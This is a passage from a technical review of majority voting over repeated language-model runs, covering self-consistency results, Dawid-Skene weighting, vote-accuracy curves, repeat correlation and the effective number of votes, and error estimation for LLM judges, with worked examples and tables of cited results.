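The paper gives no confidence interval for that 2.9-point gain. Both methods labelled the same 1,000 reviews, which makes the comparison more precise than one using separate samples of that size, where the margin of error would be about 3.7 points and the true difference could be zero. The gain would be statistically significant if one method was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 220 reviews, but the paper doesn't report that number. It also tests only one set of five seeds.

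The experiment has no token-probability baseline either. The five runs on a review repeat the same calculation, and the reported time is exactly five times that of a single run. A program could do the calculation once and get the exact median from the token probabilities in about 5.4 seconds, a twelfth of the 70B model's time. By the reasoning in the worked example, this should be about as accurate as a very large number of runs. The experiment supports the claim that a median of five random draws beats one random draw, but it doesn't show whether five runs beat one pass that doesn't draw at random.

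The experiment also didn't test a combination of different models. Niimi ran other models only one at a time, and he names combining models of different sizes as future work. The table therefore can't show whether five runs of one model with different seeds do as well as five models, or even as well as one run each of three models. The comparison with the 70B model instead tests whether computing time is better spent on more runs or on a larger model.

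### Self-consistency

Repeated runs are easier to justify when the model reasons before it answers, because a single pass then can't give the distribution of final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* proposed a method for this case in 2022. The method, *self-consistency*, counts only the final answer from each run, and it is still the standard way to vote when the model reasons first. Each answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability across all the reasoning texts that lead to it. An estimate is needed because there are too many such texts to add up their probabilities directly.

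The original experiments drew 40 answers per question, mostly at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and compared the vote with a single answer made by always taking the most likely next token. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, since voting helps little when right answers are rare.

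These comparisons included the baseline that Niimi's lacks, a single answer generated without random draws, and voting beat it by a wide margin. Choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't necessarily produce the most likely final answer. A model may slightly favour one line of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, while a dozen less likely ones all lead to the right one.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to solutions that the model considered more probable. Weighting by the raw probability of the text lowered PaLM's score to 59.9%. Raw probabilities favour short texts. Probable texts also turn up more often in the sample already, so weighting by probability counts it twice. After a correction for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1%, almost the same as the unweighted vote.

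### Gains on recent models

Recent models have less to gain, mainly because they get more questions right on the first run. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that need facts from several documents, 20 runs of Flash-Lite scored 0.4 percentage points higher than one run, or one more correct answer out of 250, at about 20 times the cost. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one run to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen.

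Loo concludes that the method is now mostly wasteful, and may even do harm, because Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 runs. The dip is weak evidence because the sample is so small. Loo also had a second model read all the solutions and pick the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes, so that model could have caused the dip. A related method, Self-MoA, has a model merge the answers into a new one. Pro's gain of 1.6 points looks small only because it had just two points left to gain.

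*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), by Althoubi, is larger and uses real votes. It ran eight model configurations eight times on each of 1,171 problems. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, appears with its reasoning mode switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Reasoning | One run | Vote of eight | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
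|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | on | 95.8% | 96.8% | 1.0 | 24% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | on | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.6 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | off | 85.2% | 88.0% | 2.8 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | off | 90.2% | 92.0% | 1.8 | 18% |

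Voting removed about a quarter of the errors, on average, both for models that reason and for models that don't. Models that reason gained 1.1 points on average and the others gained 3.5. Althoubi reports that an earlier version of the paper concluded from these gains that voting does three times as much for models that don't reason, and now calls that conclusion invalid. PaLM's gain of 17.9 points in 2022 was 41% of its errors, although on a different test and against a different baseline.

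Voting still adds several points on harder questions. On 90 problems from AIME, a contest for strong secondary-school students, reasoning models gained 9.2 points from eight runs and other models gained 4.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gains were 5.3 and 3.5 points respectively.

On MATH-500, a single run of Qwen3-8B with reasoning used fewer tokens and scored higher than voting over eight runs without it. The single run used about 5,250 tokens per problem and reached 94.8%. Each run without reasoning used about 1,200 tokens, so the eight runs used about 9,600 and reached 89.4%.

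More elaborate voting doesn't seem to recover the rest. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the runs by some sign of confidence, such as token probabilities or answer length, on every model and test. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which fits the 2022 result for PaLM.

An average gain can hide losses on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, because adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) counts a problem as a loss if expected accuracy is lower with a vote of 64 runs than with one run. According to Althoubi's summary of the results, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the GPQA Diamond problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another.

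In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 new contest problems from 2025 and 2026 to three open reasoning models and took a vote over 16 runs. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one run gave the right answer in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so no counting rule could have corrected the other 57%. They then drew eight more runs from the same model and let these overrule the vote if at least five agreed on a different answer, which rarely happened. Having the model write programs and running them worked better, correcting 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturning 0.7 right ones at the same threshold.

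These tests all used either Gemini 2.5 or open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The pattern suggests that those models would gain only on questions they still sometimes get wrong.

### Weighting the workers with Dawid-Skene

The rules so far weight every run equally. With human annotators, unequal weights are often better, because some people are more careful than others. The Dawid-Skene model estimates how reliable each annotator is without needing any correct labels.

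It describes each annotator by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true label. One annotator might call 20% of the four-star reviews five stars and almost never make the opposite mistake. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of students by how engaged they looked, sets out the procedure:

1. Estimate the most likely true label of each item from all the annotators' labels.
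2. Treat those estimates as correct and compute each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the true labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In step 3, *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) defines the score of a candidate label y as the prior probability of y multiplied, for each annotator, by the probability that the annotator would give the label they gave if y were true.

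Suppose annotator A answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A says yes, and B and C say no. The score for yes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the score for no is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The model therefore gives yes an 80% probability and chooses it over the majority answer. If all three annotators were right 70% of the time, yes would score 0.063 and no would score 0.147, so the model would choose the majority answer.

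The annotators can be language models instead of people. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends treating each model as an annotator when the models' answers often differ or when one model seems biased, such as by scoring everything too high. It also describes GLAD, a simpler related method that gives each annotator one ability score and each item one difficulty score.

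Workers that differ only in their random seed all have the same true confusion matrix, so the method has no real differences between them to use, as in the example with three equally good annotators. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally common, the correct weights give the same result as a plain majority vote. The method will still adjust the weights to fit chance differences between the workers. It also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, but runs of the same model do not.

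If a program resets the seed before every review, the procedure will also detect and correct for each worker's apparent generosity or harshness, even though this comes from the seed and would change with a different one. The method becomes useful once the workers differ in a lasting way, for example if each has its own example review or is a different model.

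## Why does adding more runs stop helping?

Every extra run takes as much compute as the first, but the gains soon shrink. On each item, adding runs moves the vote towards the answer that the model gives most often. Once the vote settles there, more runs don't change the result. If that answer is wrong, adding runs only makes the vote more likely to choose it. Liu calculates the effect on accuracy for questions with two possible answers.

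### Three votes on one item

On an item that a single run gets right with probability q, Condorcet's formula for three votes gives q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which simplifies to:

P(vote of three is right) = 3q² − 2q³

A majority vote over three runs raises accuracy on items the model usually gets right and lowers it on items it usually gets wrong. If q is the probability that a single run is correct, accuracy rises to 64.8% on an item with q = 0.6 and falls to 10.4% on an item with q = 0.2. It is unchanged only when q is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

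Accuracy on a data set is the average accuracy over its items. Liu calls this average, as a function of the number of votes, the *vote-accuracy curve*.

### A data set with three kinds of item

If 60% of the items in a data set are easy (q = 0.95), 25% are uncertain (q = 0.6) and 15% are misleading (q = 0.2), a single run is right 75% of the time on average. The last row of the table shows how voting would perform if q were 0.75 on every item, as with the independent voters in Condorcet's theorem.

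| Items | 1 run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (60%) | 95.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Uncertain (25%) | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Misleading (15%) | 20.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Whole data set | 75.0% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 81.2% | 85% |
| Independent votes, all at 75% | 75.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 99.7% | 100% |

Five runs gain 2.9 points here, whereas five independent voters would gain 14.6. As more runs are added, accuracy approaches 85%, the share of items that a single run has a better than even chance of answering correctly. Liu's general rule also adds half the share of items where that chance is exactly even, since a vote on those is right half the time regardless of the number of runs.

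Accuracy is limited to 85% because voting can't fix the errors on misleading items. A single run gets 25% of the data set wrong, with 3 percentage points coming from easy items, 10 from uncertain ones and 12 from misleading ones. Unlimited voting removes all the errors on easy and uncertain items, because the model gets those items right more often than not. But it raises the errors on misleading items from 12 points to 15, because the one run in five that gets such an item right is always outvoted.

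Most of the slow improvement after five votes comes from the uncertain items. An item with q = 0.6 needs about 65 votes before the majority is right 95% of the time, and one with q = 0.51 needs about 6,800, so a curve can look flat long before it reaches its limit.

### Curves that change direction

In a companion paper, Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives a formula for what two more votes do to a single item. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the item's accuracy by:

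C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n + 1) × (2q − 1)

Adding two votes to an odd number of votes can change the result only if the margin was one vote. Two right votes can then turn a loss into a win, and two wrong votes can turn a win into a loss. The formula is the probability of the first change minus the probability of the second. Its last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below, so accuracy on a single item never switches between rising and falling as votes are added.

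The middle factor determines how long an item keeps changing as votes are added. The product q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half, and each step raises it to a higher power. Items with q far from one half therefore change quickly and then stop, while those with q close to one half change slowly for a long time. In the worked example, when the number of votes goes from three to five, the easy items add 0.37 points, the uncertain ones add 0.86, and the misleading ones subtract 0.69.

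If the fast items and the slow ones pull in opposite directions, the average can turn round. These three data sets all start at 75%:

| Items in the data set | 1 run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 25 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at 0.95, 25% at 0.6, 15% at 0.2 | 75.0% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 78.6% | 81.2% | 85% |
| 70% at 0.9, 30% at 0.4 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 77.9% | 74.6% | 70% |
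| 60% at 1, 20% at 0.55, 20% at 0.2 | 75.0% | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 80% |

In the second row, the items at 0.9 make almost all their gains within five votes, while the items at 0.4 keep getting worse. Someone who tried three and five votes would see an improvement and might well then choose 25, which is worse than a single run. The curve in the last row falls at first and passes its starting point only at about 50 votes.

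*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy often rises and then falls as the number of language model calls grows. It attributed this to a mix of easy questions, on which more calls improve accuracy, and difficult ones, on which more calls reduce it. Liu cites the paper's example of GPT-3.5 answering multiple-choice physics questions.

### How strongly the runs are correlated

Running every item many times would reveal each item's q, but that takes a lot of compute. Liu's main result is that two runs per item reveal a good deal about the curve if the correct answers are known.

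Two averages summarise the pairs of runs. The first, μ, is the mean of q over all items, which is also the accuracy of a single run. The second, ν, is the mean of q². Since two runs on the same item are both right with probability q², ν is the share of items on which both runs are right. The repeat correlation follows from the two:

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

ρ would be 0 if every item had the same q, because ν would equal μ², and 1 if the model got each item either always right or always wrong, because ν would equal μ. Here ρ is computed over all items, whatever their true label.

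In the worked example, μ is 0.75 and ν is 0.6 × 0.9025 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.6375, so ρ = (0.6375 − 0.5625) / 0.1875 = 0.4. If the first run on a random item is right, the second is right with probability 0.6375 / 0.75, or 85%. If the first is wrong, the second is right with probability 45%. The difference between these two probabilities is ρ.

### The effective number of votes

Repeated runs on one item are correlated, much like interviews with members of one household. Interviewing five people who live together gives less information than interviewing five strangers, because members of a household resemble one another. Survey researchers have a standard correction for this kind of correlation.

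The share of correct answers among N runs on a randomly chosen item varies for two reasons. Items differ in difficulty, which contributes the variance of q, ρμ(1 − μ). Runs on the same item also differ by chance, which contributes (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) / N. Only the second part shrinks as N grows. In the worked example, the total variance is 0.075 + 0.1125 / N.

With independent votes, the variance would be μ(1 − μ) divided by the number of votes. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for that number gives the effective number of votes:

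N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Runs (ρ = 0.4) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 25 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.36 | 2.50 |

As N grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, or 2.5 here, because adding runs doesn't reduce the variation in difficulty between items. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the same ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts* and note that returns diminish quickly. The effective number reaches half the ceiling at (1 − ρ)/ρ runs, which is 1.5 in this example.

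The effective number is useful for planning an evaluation. Suppose 1,000 labelled items are sampled from a much larger population to estimate the accuracy of a single run. With one run per item, the standard error is 1.37 percentage points. Five runs per item reduce it to 0.99 points, and unlimited runs to 0.87. One run on each of 2,500 items would also give 0.87, so if labels are cheap, new items are usually a better use of the computing budget than more runs.

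Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use the same formula with a different meaning of ρ in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which mainly covers model runs that read each other's answers. They write that independent sampling has ρ = 0 by construction, so N runs count as N independent runs. That is correct within one item but not across a data set. Bay and Yearick separate the two levels and find that, for a small Llama model, almost all of the correlation comes from differences between problems and almost none remains between runs on the same problem.

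### Why the effective number does not give the vote's accuracy

The effective number describes the precision of an average. A majority vote depends instead on whether the model's chance of answering each item correctly is above or below one half. Items with chances of 0.51 and 0.49 have almost the same effect on an average, but with enough votes the first is almost always marked right and the second almost always wrong.

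The data sets below all have μ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.4. Five runs therefore have an effective number of 1.92 in each, and adding more runs cannot raise it above 2.5.

| Items in the data set | 1 run | 3 votes | 5 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% at 0.85, 11.8% at 0 | 75.0% | 82.9% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| 60% at 0.95, 25% at 0.6, 15% at 0.2 | 75.0% | 77.3% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| 54.5% at 1, 45.5% at 0.45 | 75.0% | 73.9% | 73.0% | 54.5% |

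Liu proves that the top and bottom rows are the extremes for three votes. For any data set with a given μ and ρ, three-vote accuracy lies between these bounds, where s stands for μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ):

- lowest: μ + s × [2μ(1 − ρ) − 1]
- highest: μ + s × [2μ + 2ρ(1 − μ) − 1]

With three votes, the gap between them is never more than 12.5 points. With unlimited votes it can be much wider, because a tiny change in q near one half can completely change the result. For μ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.4, Liu's formulas put the limit between 52.5% and 97.5%. Two runs per item are therefore fairly useful for estimating the accuracy of three votes, but not of hundreds.

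Jury theorists had encountered the same problem with human voters. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews a 2010 result by Kaniovski, who showed that the voters' competence and pairwise correlation do not determine the majority's accuracy, because voters with the same competence and correlation can depend on each other in quite different ways.

### A test for a guaranteed gain

The lower bound leads to a simple test. If μ is above one half, three votes are certain to beat one run, whatever the mix of items, exactly when:

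ρ < 1 − 1/(2μ)

Counting pairs of runs is one way to check the same condition. It holds when pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with no right answers.

The worked example fails the test. With μ = 0.75, ρ would have to be below 0.333, and it is 0.4. Equivalently, exactly one of two runs is right on 22.5% of items and both are wrong on 13.75%, so the first figure would have to exceed 27.5%, twice the second. Voting over three runs still raises accuracy by 2.3 points. Failing the test means only that two runs per item cannot rule out a loss from voting. If each run had a probability of 1 of being right on 54.5% of items and 0.45 on the rest, the results for pairs of runs would be the same, but voting would lower accuracy.

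Passing this test guarantees a gain from three votes, but not from more. The data set with 70% of items at 0.9 and 30% at 0.4 passes, with a ρ of 0.28. Three votes raise its accuracy by 3.6 points, but with more votes accuracy eventually falls towards 70%.

A single run per item cannot guarantee that voting will improve accuracy. A model that scores 75% might always be right on 75% of the items and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting would change nothing. Voting over three runs can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the rate at which one of two runs is right and the other is wrong.

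### Liu's experiments

Liu tested three small open models on two yes-or-no tasks. The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and in QNLI it is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. He ran each model at temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2 on 8,192 items per task, with five runs per item. The table gives the gains at the lowest and highest temperatures, in percentage points.

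| Task and model | One run, temp. 0.2 | One run, temp. 2 | ρ, temp. 0.2 | ρ, temp. 2 | Gain from 5 votes, temp. 0.2 | Gain from 5 votes, temp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B | 80.7% | 75.5% | 0.88 | 0.42 | +0.08 | +2.47 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 83.0% | 80.2% | 0.87 | 0.52 | +0.08 | +1.98 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 83.9% | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0.87 | 0.23 | −0.06 | +2.57 |
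| QQP, Phi-4-mini | 70.6% | 71.0% | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.32 |
| QQP, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 80.9% | 0.97 | 0.86 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

A higher temperature lowered ρ for every model on both tasks, and the gains from voting were generally larger. But much of that gain only made up for the higher temperature making each run worse. At a temperature of 2, five votes brought Llama to roughly 78% on QNLI, still below the 80.7% it reached with one run at 0.2. The same happened on QQP, so raising the temperature to make voting work left Llama below its best single run.

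Qwen was the most accurate model on both tasks and gained almost nothing from voting. Its largest gain from five votes at any temperature was 0.17 points, on QNLI at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, two Qwen runs on the same QNLI item differed in correctness only about 0.6% of the time. After allowing for sampling error, Liu could rule out a gain of half a point from either three or five votes.

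The test for a guaranteed gain is quite strict in practice. None of these 18 combinations of task, model and temperature passes it on its estimated μ and ρ, although several gained more than a point from three votes.

To see it pass, Liu chose two further settings on development data and tested them on new items. In one, Llama received longer QQP pairs at a temperature of 2. In the other, Phi received QNLI questions at the same temperature, with the wording drawn at random for each run. He ran each of 6,144 items twice. In the Llama setting, exactly one run was right on 2,310 items and neither was right on 966, so the ratio of the first count to the second was above two.

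| Setting | μ | ρ | ρ must be below | Guaranteed gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, long QQP pairs | 65.5% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.70 points | 3.22 points (1.70 to 4.75) |
| Phi, random QNLI wording | 74.1% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.72 points | 4.65 points (3.38 to 5.93) |

The guaranteed gains allow for sampling error, and Liu measured the actual gains with a third run on 1,024 of the items. The results confirm that the test can identify a useful case in advance, but they do not show that the design is good. On the same items, the Phi setting reached 81.2% with three votes, while asking the plain question once gave 84.3%. The random wording had made single runs worse, and voting recovered only part of the loss.

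Voting also reversed one ranking on QNLI. With one run, Phi at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at 0.2, but it was 0.37 points ahead with three votes and 1.04 ahead with five. Llama at 0.2 nearly always repeated its answers, so it had little to gain from voting. Anyone who plans to use voting should therefore compare models with the number of votes they plan to use. In this case, though, a single run of Phi at 0.2 would have beaten both.

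### Forecasting the rest of the curve

The bounds hold for every possible mix of items. A single forecast needs an assumption about how q varies. One of Liu's models, borrowed from educational testing, supposes that item difficulty follows a bell curve and chooses the curve that matches μ and ρ. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the forecasts are as follows, with independent votes added for comparison:

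| ρ | 3 votes | 5 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 77.2% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 82.0% |
| 0.5 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 70.2% | 70.3% | 70.4% |

In the 18 settings, the forecasts were off by about 0.2 points on average for both three and five votes. The limit is harder to forecast. For the worked example, where μ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.4, this model gives a limit of about 80%, but the true limit is 85%.

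Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, show how wrong a forecast can be if it ignores the correlation between runs. They ran three open models 32 times on each problem in samples from GSM8K, a school maths test, and counted a vote as right only if more than half of the runs were right, with half credit for an exact tie. If the runs had been independent across the whole test, Qwen2.5-7B's vote would have scored 100.0%, but it scored 81.9%. Mistral-7B's single runs were right about 43% of the time. With independent runs, its vote would have fallen to 20.6%, but it scored 42.4%.

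A model that lets q vary between problems came within 1.5 points for all three, although the researchers had fitted it to the same data. In a fairer test, they fitted it to four runs on half of the problems and predicted the result of 32 runs on the other half. The average error was 3.3 to 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 for the forecast that treats runs as independent.

### Questions with more than two possible answers

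When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. It only has to be the most common. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, illustrate this with a maths problem to which a model answers 111 in 40% of runs, 1 in 25%, 2 in 20% and 702 in 15%. If 111 is correct, then q is 0.4, and the two-option formula would predict that voting does harm. Here is what happens if the most common answer wins and a random draw settles ties:

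| Rule | 1 run | 3 votes | 5 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer wins | 40.0% | 44.6% | 50.5% | 100% |
| More than half must be right | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 0% |

The right answer wins because the wrong runs split their votes among different answers. If they had all agreed on one, that answer would have won.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that as the number of runs grows, accuracy approaches the share of items on which the correct answer is the model's most probable one. By the same reasoning, when star ratings are combined by a median, accuracy approaches the share of items on which the model's median rating is correct.

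How fast a vote settles depends on how far ahead the leading answer is. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines an item's *vote margin* as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one. As votes are added, the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially if the margin is positive, and the chance of a right result shrinks exponentially if it is negative.

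For a weak model, choosing the most common answer can work much better than requiring a true majority. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a Llama model with one billion parameters. A single run was right about 27% of the time. The model gave the right answer in more than half of its runs on only 20% of the problems, so requiring a true majority would do worse than a single run. But the right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, so choosing the most common answer reached 45% accuracy. At least one of the 256 runs was right on 88% of the problems, so the model can solve many problems that counting votes will never get right.

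With a stronger model, the two rules give nearly the same accuracy. Liu ran Qwen3-14B nine times on 496 GSM8K problems, where single runs were 91.9% accurate. Requiring a majority raised accuracy to 92.7%, and taking the most common answer raised it to 93.3%.

Voting over more runs can also reinforce stable errors, even when average accuracy improves. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that voting over 64 runs raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, from 34.2% to 36.9%, even though it lowered accuracy on most questions. The average can still rise because a question the model gets right in 10% of runs can lose only 10 points, while one on which the right answer leads with 40% can gain 60. Some losses were large, up to 47 points on one question, where the right answer must have appeared in at least 47% of runs and still lost the vote.

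The number of runs needed to reach the limit varies. In Bay and Yearick's data, accuracy had nearly levelled off by 64 runs. Komiyama and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, kept rising between 10 and 100 runs on all four of their test sets. They suggest drawing runs one at a time and stopping once one answer is clearly ahead. An item on which the first few runs all agree then needs very few runs, and the saved runs can go to items where two answers are close.

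## How different are repeated runs in practice, and what makes them more so?

On labelling tasks, repeated runs of one model are usually very similar. The most detailed measurements are in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, by Google researchers Zhang and Martinez (2025), who collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

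### Ten runs worth fewer than two

Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge whether another model's response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Human annotators had already determined the correct verdicts. The study used 150 items from VerifyBench, where half the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder version, of which 24 had correct responses. Each model judged every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7 under each of three prompts. The first prompt came from the benchmark, the second also asked how difficult the item was, and the third left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself. The combinations of model, prompt and item set gave 42 settings.

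They computed the repeat correlation ρ separately for the correct and the incorrect responses. Otherwise even a judge whose runs were independent within each group would show a high ρ, simply because it accepts most correct responses and rejects most incorrect ones. On the balanced set, ρ within one true label ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula for the effective number of votes, ten runs were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. These are the results with the benchmark's own prompt:

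| Judge | ρ within one true label | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.885 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.50 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.711 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.812 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.804 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.878 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
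| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Model size makes no obvious difference, since the two highest correlations belong to a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 26 billion. Across all 42 settings, the ceiling for unlimited runs was between 1.04 and 3.13.

The models' own difficulty ratings accounted for at most 35% of the extra variation between items, and usually for less than 15%. One reason is that the models rated nearly every item as easy. One model put all 250 items in the two easiest of five levels.

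Counting the ten runs as ten independent observations makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small at the median correlation across the 42 settings. For example, if a judge sees 75 incorrect responses ten times each and accepts them 15% of the time, treating these as 750 independent judgments gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. With a ρ of 0.7, the correct figure is 3.5 points, compared with 4.1 points for a single run per response.

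Zhang and Martinez also simulated how such correlations affect a vote. In their simulation, 30% of the responses are correct, and the judge accepts 15% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones.

| ρ within one true label | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 86.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| Vote of ten | 99.6% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.5% |

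The simulation assumes a particular spread of difficulty between items, so the gain could be larger or smaller on another data set with the same ρ. Still, four of the seven judges in the first table have a ρ above 0.75, and above that level ten votes gain half a point or less in this example.

The measurements cover one kind of task, checking a response against a reference answer, at one temperature and with extended reasoning switched off in the models where that was possible. This task often leaves little room for doubt, so runs may well vary more on other tasks.

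### Estimating error rates from repeated runs

Some researchers use repeated runs to estimate how often a model is wrong when they have no human labels. They usually fit a *latent class model*, a relative of Dawid-Skene in which every run has the same error rates. It has three unknowns: the share of items that are truly positive, the rate at which the model accepts negative items, and the rate at which it rejects positive ones. The researchers choose the values that best fit the number of runs, out of ten, that accepted each item.

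The standard version assumes that runs are independent once the true label is fixed, so that the counts follow a mixture of two binomial distributions. This assumption can give wrong estimates. Suppose the simulated judge's ten runs always agree. Out of 1,000 responses, 300 are correct, and the judge accepts 270 of these and 105 of the 700 incorrect ones in all ten runs. This gives 375 responses with ten acceptances and 625 with none, the same counts that a perfect judge would produce if 375 responses were correct. Under the independence assumption, an incorrect response would practically never get ten acceptances, so the best fit has error rates of zero and puts the share of correct responses at 37.5% instead of 30%.

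The results were similar with the real judgments. In all 42 settings, the binomial model's 95% intervals for false acceptance did not contain the rate calculated from the human labels, and the model underestimated the two error rates combined, by a median of 31 percentage points.

Zhang and Martinez fix the model by giving each item its own chance of acceptance. They draw that chance from a beta distribution, whose mean is the false acceptance rate for incorrect responses and one minus the false rejection rate for correct ones. An extra parameter, ρ, sets how widely the chances vary around the mean. When ρ is 0, the new *beta-binomial* model is the same as the old one. Estimating ρ along with the other parameters requires at least five runs per item, because with four, two different sets of values can sometimes fit the same counts equally well.

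On the balanced set, the new intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings. They also contained the true share of correct responses in 19, up from 13 with the binomial model. However, the intervals for false acceptance were 53 points wide on average, up from 4. That width correctly reflects how little can be learned from the runs, but it makes the intervals of limited use to someone who needs to know whether the rate is 10% or 40%.

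The repair fails when the judge is no better than chance. The model assumes that the judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, but in seven settings, all on the harder items without a reference answer, the judge accepted incorrect responses at least as often. The fit then effectively swaps the two labels, and its intervals missed both error rates in all seven.

The beta-binomial model also does poorly when runs are very highly correlated, since at a ρ of 1 all the runs on an item amount to one observation. In the simulation, the judge's two error rates add up to 25 points. With ten runs per item, the model underestimated that total by 10 points at a ρ of 0.75 and by about 19 at 0.9. Several of the real judges had a ρ in that range.

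A few human labels help more than extra runs do, at least for estimating the overall share of correct responses. In the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, labelling a tenth of the items reduced the average error in that estimate from 12.2 points to 2.7. The researchers chose those items to match the true proportions, which makes the result look somewhat better than it otherwise would. Labels didn't improve the verdicts on individual items.

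### Why other studies find unstable verdicts

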